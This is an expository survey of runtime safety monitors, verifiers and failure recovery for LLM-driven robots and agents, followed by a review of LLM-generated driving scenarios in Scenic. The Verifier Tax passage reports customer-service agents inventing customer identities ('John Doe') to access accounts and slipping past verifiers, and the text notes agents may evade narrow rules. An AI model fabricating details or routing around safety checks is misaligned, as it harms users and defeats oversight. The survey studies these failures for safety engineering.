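Blocking unsafe actions is useful, but the purpose of a robot is to finish its task safely. Dantas and colleagues measure this with the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating a safety requirement. To get from blocked actions to safe success, a developer needs an argument like this:

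1. The monitor recognises every unsafe action.
2. It blocks each one in time.
3. Blocking an action leaves the machine in a safe state, or able to reach one.
4. The agent then finds a safe way to finish the task.
5. Therefore, the task ends in safe success.

Recognising every unsafe action is hard because some actions are dangerous only because of earlier ones. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, with unrelated steps in between. Six language models were tested on household plans, some of which contained hidden harmful behaviour like this. When a model classified a plan as harmful, it was right at least 90% of the time, but several models missed a large share of the harmful plans. A formal monitor would detect the danger in the bleach example only if it had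 a suitable rule and tracked the cup's contents.

Whether a system can block an unsafe action in time depends on how far ahead it looks. A barrier function slows the robot well before it reaches the limit, if the brakes and sensors are good enough. AgentSpec's 10-metre rule and ProbGuard's shortest warnings may leave too little time to intervene.

Blocking can also leave the machine in a dangerous state. If ProbGuard stops the robot on the porch, nobody goes back to turn off the stove, so the intervention can cause the violation it was meant to prevent. Separate safety hardware that cuts the robot's power would have the same problem. A shield built by solving a game avoids this problem within its model, because it allows only states from which a safe action will always be available.

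In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) study the last step, finding another safe way to finish. They tested customer-service agents that changed airline bookings and retail orders, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some set-ups, the same language model also acted as a verifier, checking each proposed action before it ran. If it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, which happened in only 28 runs.

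For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the unsafe actions. Yet the models safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model, task type and verifier, and 5.3% in the eighth. With a verifier that had the retail policy rules, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of the retail tasks, but only 0.6% safely.

Many of the failures involved invented customer details. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give identifying information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system gave it access to an account. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. Across the study, verifiers stepped in just over once per run on average, so the 94.1% figure probably leaves out most of these inventions. If so, the verifier failed to detect many unsafe actions.

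Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a block, but the agents rarely succeeded even without one. In the set-ups with a verifier, they completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the only problem was a rejected action, counting unsafe completions in both cases. Safe success was no higher than 2.6% without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from 0.7% to about 5% with one. The study therefore shows that blocking actions wasn't enough to produce safe success, but it doesn't show that blocking caused the low rate. With a verifier, the agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

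These results come from software agents, and nobody has replicated them on robots. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication. Larger models might recover better after a block, and household robots have no customer details to invent. But a robot could still get around a narrow rule in a similar way. If a rule forbids pouring water on a laptop, the agent might set a full mug on the keyboard, where it could tip over without triggering the rule.

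## Detecting failure and recovering from it

A blocked action or a dropped cup leaves a machine partway through its task. Recovery from that point takes four main forms:

- Retrying: the robot repeats the failed step, which makes sense after bad luck such as a slipped grip.
- Replanning: the planner looks for different steps because the original ones can't work.
- Asking a person: the robot requests a decision or a missing piece of information.
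- Moving to a safe state: the machine gives up the task, at least for now, and goes to a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that retrying would never have fixed. Someone told a robot arm to put any two blocks in a bowl, and it tried to lift one that the researchers had made too heavy for it. After a hint that the block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task.

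### Safe states for different machines

An emergency stop works well for many robot arms, but not for every machine.

| Machine | What a sudden stop may cause | A possible safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm on a bench | usually nothing, unless it is holding something hot or heavy | holding still with the motors powered |
| Car in a live lane | a collision from behind | parked off the road |
| Drone in flight | a fall | landed on a clear site |
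| Running chemical reactor | a build-up of heat or pressure | reduced feed, with the cooling still on |

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how plant operators respond when a fault falls outside the automatic logic. They read the alarms, procedures and process trends, then work out how to reach a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown.

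*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) defines safe states more formally, as recovery regions. A recovery region is a set of states that the controller can keep the machine inside indefinitely once it arrives. The drone in the paper had two, an alternative landing site and a holding zone where it could hover. Hovering is indefinitely safe only if the model ignores the battery, so a real drone would soon need another plan. Safe states can also become unavailable, as in one test where other drones occupied both landing sites and left only the holding zone.

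### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

A robot can't recover from a failure it hasn't detected. SayCan, the kitchen planner, proceeded as if every skill had worked. Huang and colleagues added feedback to it, so that after each skill the language model's prompt includes whether the skill succeeded and which objects are present. The model then decides whether to continue, retry or replan.

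In some of the 120 trials on a kitchen robot, people deliberately made its skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Feedback on whether each skill succeeded raised this to 48.7%, and adding a list of objects raised it to 60.4%. A person supplied the list, so the last figure doesn't show what the robot could do with its own cameras.

This feedback arrives only at the end of a skill. If a robot drops a box while carrying it across a room, it may walk to its destination before it replans. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the language model write constraints along with each step, such as "the robot is holding the box" while the robot walks. A vision-language model then answers a yes-or-no question about each constraint every 0.2 seconds. If an answer is "no", the robot abandons the skill and the language model replans immediately.

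In a simulated test, a humanoid robot carried a box that had a 4% chance of falling each second. SayCan succeeded in 42% of trials, Inner Monologue in 46% and DoReMi in 94%. When Guo and colleagues gave Inner Monologue perfect feedback, it succeeded in 96% of trials but took 61 seconds on average. A version of DoReMi with a fine-tuned vision model matched that success rate and averaged 37 seconds. Most of DoReMi's constraints protected the task rather than people, although "no obstacle in front" protected both. In the most cluttered course, that constraint raised the success rate from 40% to 90%.

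The vision model was DoReMi's weak point. In the hardest setting of a food-collecting task with many objects in view, DoReMi succeeded only 37% of the time. Fine-tuning the vision model on 128 labelled images raised this to 91%. If "positive" in the published error counts means that a constraint holds, the original model missed 8 of 33 violations and raised false alarms in 27 of 105 normal cases. After fine-tuning, it missed 1 of the 33 violations and raised 6 false alarms.

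Even a false-alarm rate of 6 in 105 is high for a check that runs five times a second. If the errors were independent, the check would raise a false alarm about every 3.5 seconds. A plant that shut down at every alarm could not tolerate this, but DoReMi can, because a false alarm only causes replanning, which may well return the same skill.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

DoReMi detects only failures that break one of its written constraints. Another approach is to record the machine during normal operation and flag anything that looks different. Sinha and colleagues turn each observation into a short text, such as a list of the objects in view, and convert the text into a vector with a small language model. A program compares the vector with stored ones from earlier, uneventful runs and raises an alarm if even the closest matches differ by more than a set threshold. The researchers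 chose the threshold so that about one normal observation in 20 triggers a false alarm.

The detector was tested on simulated driving scenes modelled on real perception failures, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. With a version of Mistral 7B, it caught 95% of the abnormal scenes and raised false alarms in 5% of the normal ones. With MPNet, a much smaller model, it caught only 69%. The detector was given the correct list of objects in each scene, so it would probably do worse with a real camera system. On a drone's onboard computer, MPNet took 0.028 seconds and Mistral 0.32 seconds. The drone's controller updates about ten times a second, so only the less accurate model, MPNet, was fast enough.

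This kind of detector flags unfamiliar things, whether or not they are dangerous. An image-based version had a 5% false alarm rate when its stored records included the test routes. The rate rose to 57% when they didn't, because ordinary scenery on a new route also looked abnormal.

Industrial detectors can work on the same principle. *OperAItor* (2026), a system of agents for chemical plants, uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that learns how a plant's measurements normally vary together. The T² statistic grows when the plant moves unusually far along a learned pattern, and the Q statistic grows when the measurements stop fitting the learned patterns. Once this method has confirmed a fault, the system also uses it to check the recovery, and counts the plant as fully recovered only when both statistics are back below their limits.

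### Finding the cause

An alarm may give little information about what went wrong. In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) use a language model to diagnose failures from a robot's recordings. Software first summarises the camera images, sounds and robot states as text. The language model judges in order whether the robot achieved each of the plan's subgoals. At the first unmet subgoal, it looks back through the detailed record for a cause. In one example, the robot tried to put a pot on a burner at 44 seconds but had dropped it at 36 seconds. If the robot met every subgoal and the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan.

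Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated failures. Human raters judged its explanation correct and informative for 88.4% of execution failures and 84.2% of planning failures. A planner that received the explanation then completed about 80% of the tasks. Without it, the planner completed 41.9% after execution failures and 56.1% after planning failures.

The simulator supplied the true identity and state of every object, so the 80% figure is optimistic. In tests with recordings from a real arm, removing the audio lowered accuracy by around 20%, both in explaining execution failures and in estimating when they occurred. A camera may miss an object hitting the floor or a burner igniting under a pot, but a microphone can pick up both. The method runs after the attempt has ended, so it can help the next attempt but can't prevent the failure it explains.

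### Reacting quickly and choosing slowly

A drone that detects something strange on its landing pad can't simply wait in place for a language model to reason about it. Sinha and colleagues use a fast detector to flag the anomaly and a larger language model to decide whether it is dangerous and, if so, which recovery region to use. While the model reasons, a controller keeps the drone on a path from which it can still reach the available regions.

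The controller repeatedly plans one path to the original goal and one to each available recovery region. The recovery paths must be identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to respond. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part. The response arrives by the time the paths separate, so the drone can still take any of them. In practice, the drone usually slows down, because a slower drone has more options.

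In 500 simulated scenarios, this method always reached the recovery region that the language model chose. A planner that allowed for fallbacks but not for the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a path only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%. Sinha and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, at least one recovery region always remains reachable and the drone never breaks its motion constraints.

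One of those assumptions is that the model answers within K steps. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds, a figure from earlier work with GPT-4. In tests on the researchers' own hardware, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when it reasoned in words, and GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would travel about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9. A designer can choose a larger K, but the drone must then keep its options available for longer, so it has to fly more cautiously. The researchers leave open what the drone should do if the answer comes too late.

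The proof also doesn't cover whether the model makes the right decision. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 correctly ordered a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and needlessly ordered one for 10% of the harmless ones. For the other 11% of dangerous anomalies, the controller would carry out the model's decision and continue towards the hazard.

### Asking for help at the right time

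A robot that asked about every step would be safe but useless. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers first collect N practice scenarios and label the correct option in each. For every scenario they compute a score:

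score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option

A high score means that the model assigned the right answer a low probability. To guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets q̂ to the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. It carries out the option if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several.

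With 400 practice scenarios and a target of 85%, the position is ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. Suppose the 341st score is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot keeps both options and asks. If they get 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and picks it up.

The guarantee holds because a new scenario drawn in the same way as the practice ones is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions when all the scores are sorted. Its score therefore has at least a 341/401, or 85%, chance of being no higher than q̂, in which case the set contains the correct option. Because an unlucky set of practice scenarios could give a poor threshold, Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence. For tasks with several steps, they extend the guarantee to the whole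 task by scoring each practice run on the step where the model was least confident in the correct option.

The quality of the language model affects how often the robot asks for help, but not the guaranteed success rate. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose correct plans in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method with the same share of correct plans asked in 81%. GPT-3.5, tested without the robot, also reached 87%, but it needed help in 86% of trials. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot would probably ask less often in ordinary use.

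The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions, however. The new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the practice ones, so calibrating a robot in one kitchen gives no guarantee in another. The text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, the person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. In the office kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it failed to carry out some correct plans.

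The promise also concerns success rather than safety. An 85% success rate allows 15% of tasks to fail, and fetching the wrong drink counts the same as microwaving the metal bowl. Because the rate is an average over all scenarios, the robot could meet its target while getting a rare, dangerous request wrong every time.

### Trying a recovery on a copy of the plant

Industrial plants often have a digital twin, a simulation that reproduces the equipment and its current state. An agent can use the twin to try out a recovery before anyone applies it to the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, describe a loop with five parts:

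1. A monitoring agent compares the measurements with their limits and starts the loop when one is out of range.
2. An action agent proposes a recovery.
3. The twin simulates it.
4. A validation agent checks the result against the rules and lists any violations.
5. A reprompting agent turns that list into advice for the next proposal.

If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, a cautious fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

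To test the planning part, Vyas and Mercangöz generated 180 finite state machines, diagrams of a plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them. The largest had 25 states and 300 moves. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a permitted path from a fault back to normal operation in every case, with at most five reprompts. The loop performed well, but this is a weak argument for using a language model, since an ordinary search program can also find a path through any of these diagrams. In a second test, the model set the power of two laboratory heaters and performed about as well as a conventional controller.

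Feedback helps weaker models most. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the approach, reports that reprompting raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on a simple control task from 60% to 85%, while GPT-4o exceeded 99%.

Systems from 2026 simulate the fault in more detail. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the digital twin receives the type of fault, the plant's current condition and the proposed actions, including their timing and how quickly each setting should change. The validation agent can then reject a plan because it takes too long or requires a valve to move faster than it can. If the agents find no safe plan in the time available, they hand control to the plant's safety system.

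*OperAItor* copies the plant's current state into a digital twin when it makes a decision, and assumes that any active fault will continue, even if the test scenario will later remove it. A plan that keeps the plant running for 30 minutes can still fall short of the strict standard for full recovery because traces of the fault remain. If no plan meets that standard, the system can apply the best partial remedy, but only if the twin predicts a better outcome than doing nothing.

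The twin in those tests was an exact clone of the simulated plant, with the same equations and starting state. No real plant has an exact twin. For example, if a reactor must stay below 150°C and the twin predicts that a recovery will peak at 148°C, the recovery is safe only if the prediction is accurate enough. If the twin can be wrong by 3°C, the true peak may be 151°C, so the validator should reject the plan or require a larger margin.

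### When recovery causes the harm

Retrying assumes that the first attempt changed nothing. Huang and colleagues report that when a success detector misses a success, the robot tries again unnecessarily. This mostly wastes time if the robot is stacking blocks, but if it is filling a cup, the second pour spills hot water on the table. If the detector instead mistakes a failure for a success, the planner continues as if the cup were full.

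Retrying a failed step may be pointless even when the failure was detected correctly. When a stack of blocks collapsed in Guo and colleagues' tests, one baseline kept trying to place the next block where the top of the stack had been. DoReMi detected the collapse and rebuilt the stack from the bottom. Limiting retries matters more on a physical machine than for proposals in a digital twin, because repeated physical attempts wear parts, spill material and move objects as well as taking time.

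A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a robot put a pot on the fourth burner but lit the second. The right correction is to turn the second burner off and the fourth on. If the model had concluded only that the robot forgot to light the fourth burner, the robot would have lit it and left the empty second burner on. A check on whether the pot was heating would then have passed.

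A digital twin may not catch such a mistake. The twin in *From Detection to Action* receives the type of fault as an input, so a wrong diagnosis makes it simulate the wrong fault. If a level sensor is stuck and the agent diagnoses a blocked inlet, opening the valve further may pass the twin's check even though the real tank is already full.

Blocking an action can also push an agent towards a different unsafe route, which Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. Any new plan therefore needs the same checks as the original. PROTEA stops when its language-model judge finds a harmful step. Altaweel and colleagues mention that replanning with additional constraints follows in practice, but their algorithm doesn't include it and their main scores cover only detection.

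### Verified replanning

Engineers can use a counterexample to repair controller code before they install it, but a robot has to replan in the middle of a task, from a state that its first plan did not cover. Verifying the new plan would require a formal check from that state to the end of the task.

The check must also account for what has already happened. PROTEA describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup. Suppose a rule forbids serving drinks in that cup until someone has washed it. If the robot stops after pouring and the checker starts afresh, it has no record of the bleach and will approve a new plan to serve coffee in the cup. The checker must instead resume from the state its automaton had reached. Safety Chip can do this because it tracks its rules one action at a time, but it relies on accurate facts about the scene, which are hardest to get just after something has gone wrong.

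Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an LLM agent's whole task. They report that runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Sinha and colleagues prove that a drone can reach a fallback, but not that it can then finish its delivery safely. Vyas and Mercangöz come closer to verified replanning because their validator checks a complete path back to normal operation, although this check is only as reliable as the diagram of permitted moves.

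The 2026 work on process plants mostly adds better tests. Vyas and colleagues require an external validator, which may be symbolic or a simulation, to check every proposal before it reaches the equipment. A symbolic validator can cover every case in its model, but a simulation follows only one course of events per run, so a recovery that works in simulation may still fail if a pump responds late or a second fault appears.

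## Generating driving scenarios with language models

Developers of driving software also rely on simulation, largely because dangerous situations on the road are too rare to wait for. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) cites an estimate that a self-driving system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show statistically that it is as safe as a human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take more than 400 years to drive that far.

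A driving scenario skips the uneventful miles and starts a few seconds before the danger. Its file must describe the road and the vehicles' behaviour, and set starting positions, timing, speeds and distances as single values or ranges. Writing these files takes experts a long time. For example, one crash database kept by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, contains over 2,500 detailed reports, and turning them into simulations takes a great deal of manual work. Language models could speed this up if the scenarios they write run in a simulator and match the request.

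### A lead car that brakes suddenly

Several of these systems write scenarios in Scenic, a programming language that resembles Python and works with the CARLA simulator. Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), in *ChatScene*, give a Scenic program in which the car in front brakes as the ego vehicle approaches. The version below follows the same plan in current syntax, with different values:

```
param map = localPath('maps/Town05.xodr')
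param carla_map = 'Town05'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

behavior BrakeNearEgo(speed, gap, force):
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=speed) until (distance from self to ego) < gap
    while True:
        take SetBrakeAction(force)

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
start = new OrientedPoint on lane.centerline
ego = new Car at start
lead = new Car following roadDirection from ego for 30,
    with behavior BrakeNearEgo(speed=Range(5, 10), gap=Range(8, 20), force=Range(0.5, 1))

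require (distance to intersection) > 50
```

The first three lines choose a map and load Scenic's tools for CARLA. The next block defines the dangerous behaviour, in which the lead car follows its lane until the ego vehicle comes within a set distance, then brakes continuously. The program then picks a lane at random, places the ego vehicle on its centre line and puts the lead car 30 metres ahead along the road. The ego vehicle has no scripted behaviour because the software under test drives it. The last line rejects any starting point within 50 metres of an intersection, and Scenic then draws another.

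"Range" lets one program produce many tests. Before each run, Scenic draws a speed between 5 and 10 metres per second, a trigger distance between 8 and 20 metres, and a braking force between half and full. These ranges largely determine how hard the test is. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second when the lead car starts to brake, and both can slow by 8 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle needs about 14 metres to stop. If the lead car was travelling at 10 metres per second and the gap is 20 metres, the ego vehicle has about 26 metres to stop in, which leaves 0.8 seconds to react. If the lead car was travelling at 5 metres per second and the gap is 8 metres, the ego vehicle has less than 10 metres and can't stop in time, even if it brakes at once.

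All three ranges in Zhang and colleagues' program start at zero. A braking force near zero barely slows the car, so the car does not brake suddenly in some runs of a "sudden braking" scenario.

### Why models struggle to write Scenic directly

Zhang and colleagues report that when a model is prompted to write a whole Scenic program from a description, the code often doesn't compile or calls functions Scenic doesn't have. They suspect that the models have seen too few examples of the language.

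Scenic has behaviours called FollowLaneBehavior and LaneChangeBehavior, so a language model that continues the pattern might invent a plausible but nonexistent one, such as SuddenBrakeBehavior. Models can also copy outdated syntax from old examples. Current Scenic requires "new" before each object, as in "new Car", but the 2024 ChatScene programs leave it out, so today's compiler rejects programs that copy their syntax.

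*David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 30 descriptions, measuring how often the programs compiled and how often they could also set up a valid simulation in CARLA. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Contents of the prompt | Compiled (%) | Produced a simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0 | 0 |
| Description, reasoning steps and Scenic documentation | 23.3 | 10 |
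| Description and three example programs | 36.7 | 20 |
| Description and the three most similar examples | 66.7 | 60 |
| Description, reasoning steps, documentation and the three most similar examples | 86.7 | 70 |

Similar examples helped most, probably because a model can copy working syntax from them and change only the details. Model size mattered less. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which anyone can run on their own hardware, the 0.5-billion-parameter version wrote programs that compiled only 16.7% of the time. The 1.5-billion version reached 90%, the highest rate of any model, and the 32-billion version reached 73.3%. With 30 descriptions, one program changes a rate by more than three percentage points, so the ranking of the models in the middle means little.

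A model with a high compile rate can still produce bad scenarios, since even a file containing only comments compiles, as Bauerfeind and colleagues point out. They therefore had 11 researchers rate the simulations from five of the models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's simulations often left out key elements or added unrequested ones. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 52.8 out of 100, while the hand-written reference programs scored 93.8. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B reached about 88% of GPT-4o's score. All five models did much worse on complex scenarios, earning 337 of 500 possible points for the easy descriptions and 120 for the hard ones.

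Training a model on Scenic raises the compile rate further, but many of the programs still fail to run. In earlier work that Bauerfeind and colleagues review, 99.9% of the programs from a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model compiled, but only 58.7% produced a simulation. A program with valid syntax can still fail, for example by placing a car where the map has no road.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones were probably trained on more Scenic code. But the comparison already included GPT-5, and only 76.7% of its programs compiled when its prompt contained similar examples.

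### ChatScene: assemble programs from tested pieces

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of these failures by not letting the model write code when it generates a scenario. They first built a library of short pieces of Scenic code. They split example programs from Scenic's own collection into pieces for behaviour, road layout and starting position, and wrote a description of each piece. GPT-4 then wrote more pieces, which the researchers all checked and corrected by hand. GPT-4 also rephrased each description several times so that differently worded requests would match the same code.

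ChatScene then produces a scenario in five steps:

1. Describe: the language model writes a dangerous situation in English, such as a car in front that brakes suddenly on a straight road.
2. Split: the model divides the description into behaviour ("the car brakes suddenly when the ego approaches"), road ("a straight road") and position ("directly in front of the ego vehicle").
3. Retrieve: a small network turns each part into a vector, and a search program finds the piece of code whose description has the closest vector.
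4. Assemble: ordinary code joins the three pieces to a fixed header that sets the map and vehicle model.
5. Sample: Scenic draws values from the ranges and runs the simulation, and the system adjusts the ranges towards values that cause collisions.

For that last adjustment, the system computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values from runs that ended in a collision, then sets the new range to [μ − σ, μ + σ]. If collisions happened with trigger distances of 6, 8 and 10 metres, the mean is 8 metres and the standard deviation is about 1.6 metres, so the next runs draw from 6.4 to 9.6 metres. This quickly finds more collisions of the same kind, but it may miss others, such as those caused by a defect that appears only at 18 metres.

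The researchers tested ChatScene on SafeBench, a platform for comparing driving tests in CARLA, using eight situations such as an obstacle on a straight road, a lane change and an unprotected left turn. For each situation, the model wrote five descriptions, and the system ran each one 50 times on each of ten routes. It kept the two worst collisions from every 50 runs, which gave 100 scenes per situation. The cars tested in these scenes had learned to drive by trial and error, using three training methods.

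On average, the cars collided in 83.1% of ChatScene's scenes, compared with 67.6% for the best of four earlier methods, CARLA's own scenario generator. The difference is 15.5 percentage points, or nearly a quarter more collisions, although the abstract describes it as a 15% increase. ChatScene's advantage was largest for obstacles on a straight road (89% against 51%) and smallest for unprotected left turns (75% against 70%).

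Neither figure describes how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, because the researchers picked scenes that had made one of the three cars crash, or had severely challenged it. The cars were also very simple, sensing only the distance to the next route point, their forward speed, how fast they were turning, and whether a vehicle was in front. Such a car has little chance of avoiding a pedestrian who runs out from behind a bus stop, so the results are weak evidence about how well the scenes would challenge modern driving software.

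Zhang and colleagues also used the scenes for training. They retrained one car on scenes from eight of the ten routes and tested it on scenes from the other two, including scenes made by competing methods. Its collision rate fell from 55.9% to 4.3%, compared with 13.5% after training on scenes from the best competing method.

Some of that improvement may have come from driving less. The researchers noticed that after long training the car learned to stop, which avoids many collisions but keeps it from finishing the route. They therefore considered only versions that completed more than 30% of the route on average, which is a low threshold, and reported the one with the fewest collisions. Choosing the version this way makes the collision rate look somewhat better than it is. The comparison with the other methods is more informative than the 4.3% itself, because their versions were chosen the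 same way.

The library also has gaps, and a search for the closest piece always returns something, even when nothing fits. Bauerfeind and colleagues reused ChatScene's published programs for their own dataset and found that many of the programs did not match the descriptions that came with them, so they corrected the descriptions or rewrote the scenarios.

### Chat2Scenic: write the program one part at a time

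*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write new code but splits each request into smaller parts. The model writes these in order of dependency: the map and weather, the road and positions, the ego vehicle, the other vehicles or pedestrians one by one, and finally conditions such as when to stop. Each prompt includes all the code written so far, so the code for a lead car can use the name that an earlier step gave to the lane. The prompt also includes syntax rules, examples and the three most similar pieces of code from a library.

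The evaluation used 123 scenario descriptions, which are harder than most earlier ones. NHTSA's crash records supplied 47, United Nations vehicle regulations 52, and a CARLA driving competition the other 24. All three systems compared used Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025).

| System | Programs that ran (%) | Match with description, if it ran (%) | Match for moving objects, if it ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
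| Chat2Scenic | 76.4 | 76.1 | 58.2 |
| ChatScene | 30.1 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| NL2Scenic (whole program at once) | 16.3 | 66.8 | 33.3 |

Bauerfeind and colleagues built NL2Scenic for their comparison. In its own tests, over 80% of the best models' programs compiled, so its low rate here shows how much the result depends on the test descriptions. The bottom two rows also compare copying code from a library (ChatScene) with writing it (NL2Scenic). ChatScene's programs ran almost twice as often as NL2Scenic's, but their moving vehicles and pedestrians hardly ever did what the description required, as one would expect when the library lacks the right pieces.

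Chat2Scenic still fails to produce a running program about a quarter of the time. It also writes each program in parts, all of which have to be right. If a program has five parts and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole program is right only 77% of the time. Counting both kinds of failure, Gao and colleagues put overall accuracy at 58.2%. Chat2Scenic took 222 seconds per scenario, compared with 10 for ChatScene, though the difference hardly matters for tests prepared in advance.

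The prompts also worked much better with some models than with others. Five open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters each produced a running program at most 1.6% of the time. Bauerfeind and colleagues had found that open models of similar size did well, but they used simpler descriptions and mostly shorter prompts. Adding retrieved documentation to Chat2Scenic's prompts reduced the share of programs that ran from 76.4% to 56.9% even for Gemini, so more information does not always help when the model mainly needs a working pattern to copy.

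### PlannerForge: let other programs work out the geometry

*PlannerForge* leaves the language model almost no code to write. A user might request a Munich intersection with light traffic and a turning truck. The model converts this request into a short form with fixed fields for the place, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration. A program then downloads the real road network from OpenStreetMap, a public map, and SUMO, a traffic simulator, fills the roads with vehicles that follow each other and change lanes according to its built-in rules. The model can also suggest which vehicle should be the ego vehicle, and ordinary code sets that vehicle's goal.

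The model therefore never writes a lane number, a road shape or a path. According to *PlannerForge*, this rules out lanes that don't exist or don't connect, movements no vehicle could make, and references to parts of the map that aren't there.

In a test with 200 requests covering 50 cities, a language model produced 193 scenarios that ran with a motion planner controlling the ego vehicle. Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based tool, produced 144 such scenarios, but it received only the city name, while the language model had to interpret the whole request. The model matched between 92% and 96% of the requested cities, road types and vehicles. Its scenarios also caused collisions more often than Scenario Factory's (20.0% against 6.1%), but they took about ten times longer to make.

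Editing an existing scenario shows more directly why the division of labour helps. An earlier tool, From-Words-to-Collisions, has a language model write new coordinates for the vehicles, and only 31% of its edits were physically valid. For example, if the model places a car at points one metre apart every tenth of a second and then leaves a gap of four metres, the car jumps from 10 to 40 metres per second in a tenth of a second, which no real car can do.

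*PlannerForge* uses a language model to change a vehicle's route, driving style or goal, or to add and remove vehicles. For changes to traffic, SUMO then recomputes how everything moves. On the same 200 starting scenarios, 94.8% to 100% of the edits were valid, depending on the type of edit. Although the movements had to be possible, the edits produced 31 to 58 valid new collisions per type, against 16 for the older tool.

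Failures accumulate when the stages run in sequence. With a commercial model, 165 of 200 requests made it through generation, selection, editing, testing and adjustment of the planner, compared with 156 for an open model. Most of the failures came from choosing a scenario in the database and from edits that SUMO couldn't carry out.

The form is reliable, but it covers a narrower range of situations. It has no field for making the car in front brake when the ego vehicle is 12 metres away, which takes two lines in Scenic. The closest edit would switch the lead car to one of six preset driving styles, such as "aggressive". The other vehicles also follow fixed paths once the test starts, so they can't react to the ego vehicle.

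The form doesn't prevent misunderstandings either. *PlannerForge* claims that checking the fields catches errors such as a misread place or the wrong traffic density, and either reports them or replaces them with defaults. Such a check can reject an invalid density, but it would accept "high" even if the user requested light traffic. A default may also hide a mistake, since the scenario still runs and looks normal.

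### Starting from a crash report

Crash reports describe situations that have hurt people, whereas user requests and model-generated dangers are imagined. A report usually has a written summary and a sketch but leaves out much of what a simulator needs, such as exact speeds.

Safa and colleagues use a small model, GPT-4o mini (July 2024), to convert reports from the NHTSA database into structured descriptions. The model reads the summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules, then fills in four sections: weather and time of day, road, vehicles, and the traffic rule that someone broke. Positions are relative, such as "in front of the ego vehicle, facing the opposite way". A second prompt has the model compare each entry with the report and correct anything the evidence doesn't support.

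An ordinary program then inserts the entries into a Scenic template for a straight road, a curve, an intersection or a T-junction. If the report omits a detail, the template supplies a default or a range, so one report can produce thousands of variations with different speeds, positions and timing. Autoware, an open-source driving system, controls the ego vehicle in CARLA, while a monitor checks 11 Californian traffic rules.

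The model's output matched descriptions prepared by people on all the weather and road details, 98% of the vehicles' movements and 97% of the broken rules. Across 2,000 variations, the simulations consistently reproduced the violations in the reports, such as running a red light or crossing into the opposite lane. This is good evidence that the conversion works, but weaker evidence about Autoware, because if a scripted car runs the red light, the violation will happen however well the ego vehicle drives.

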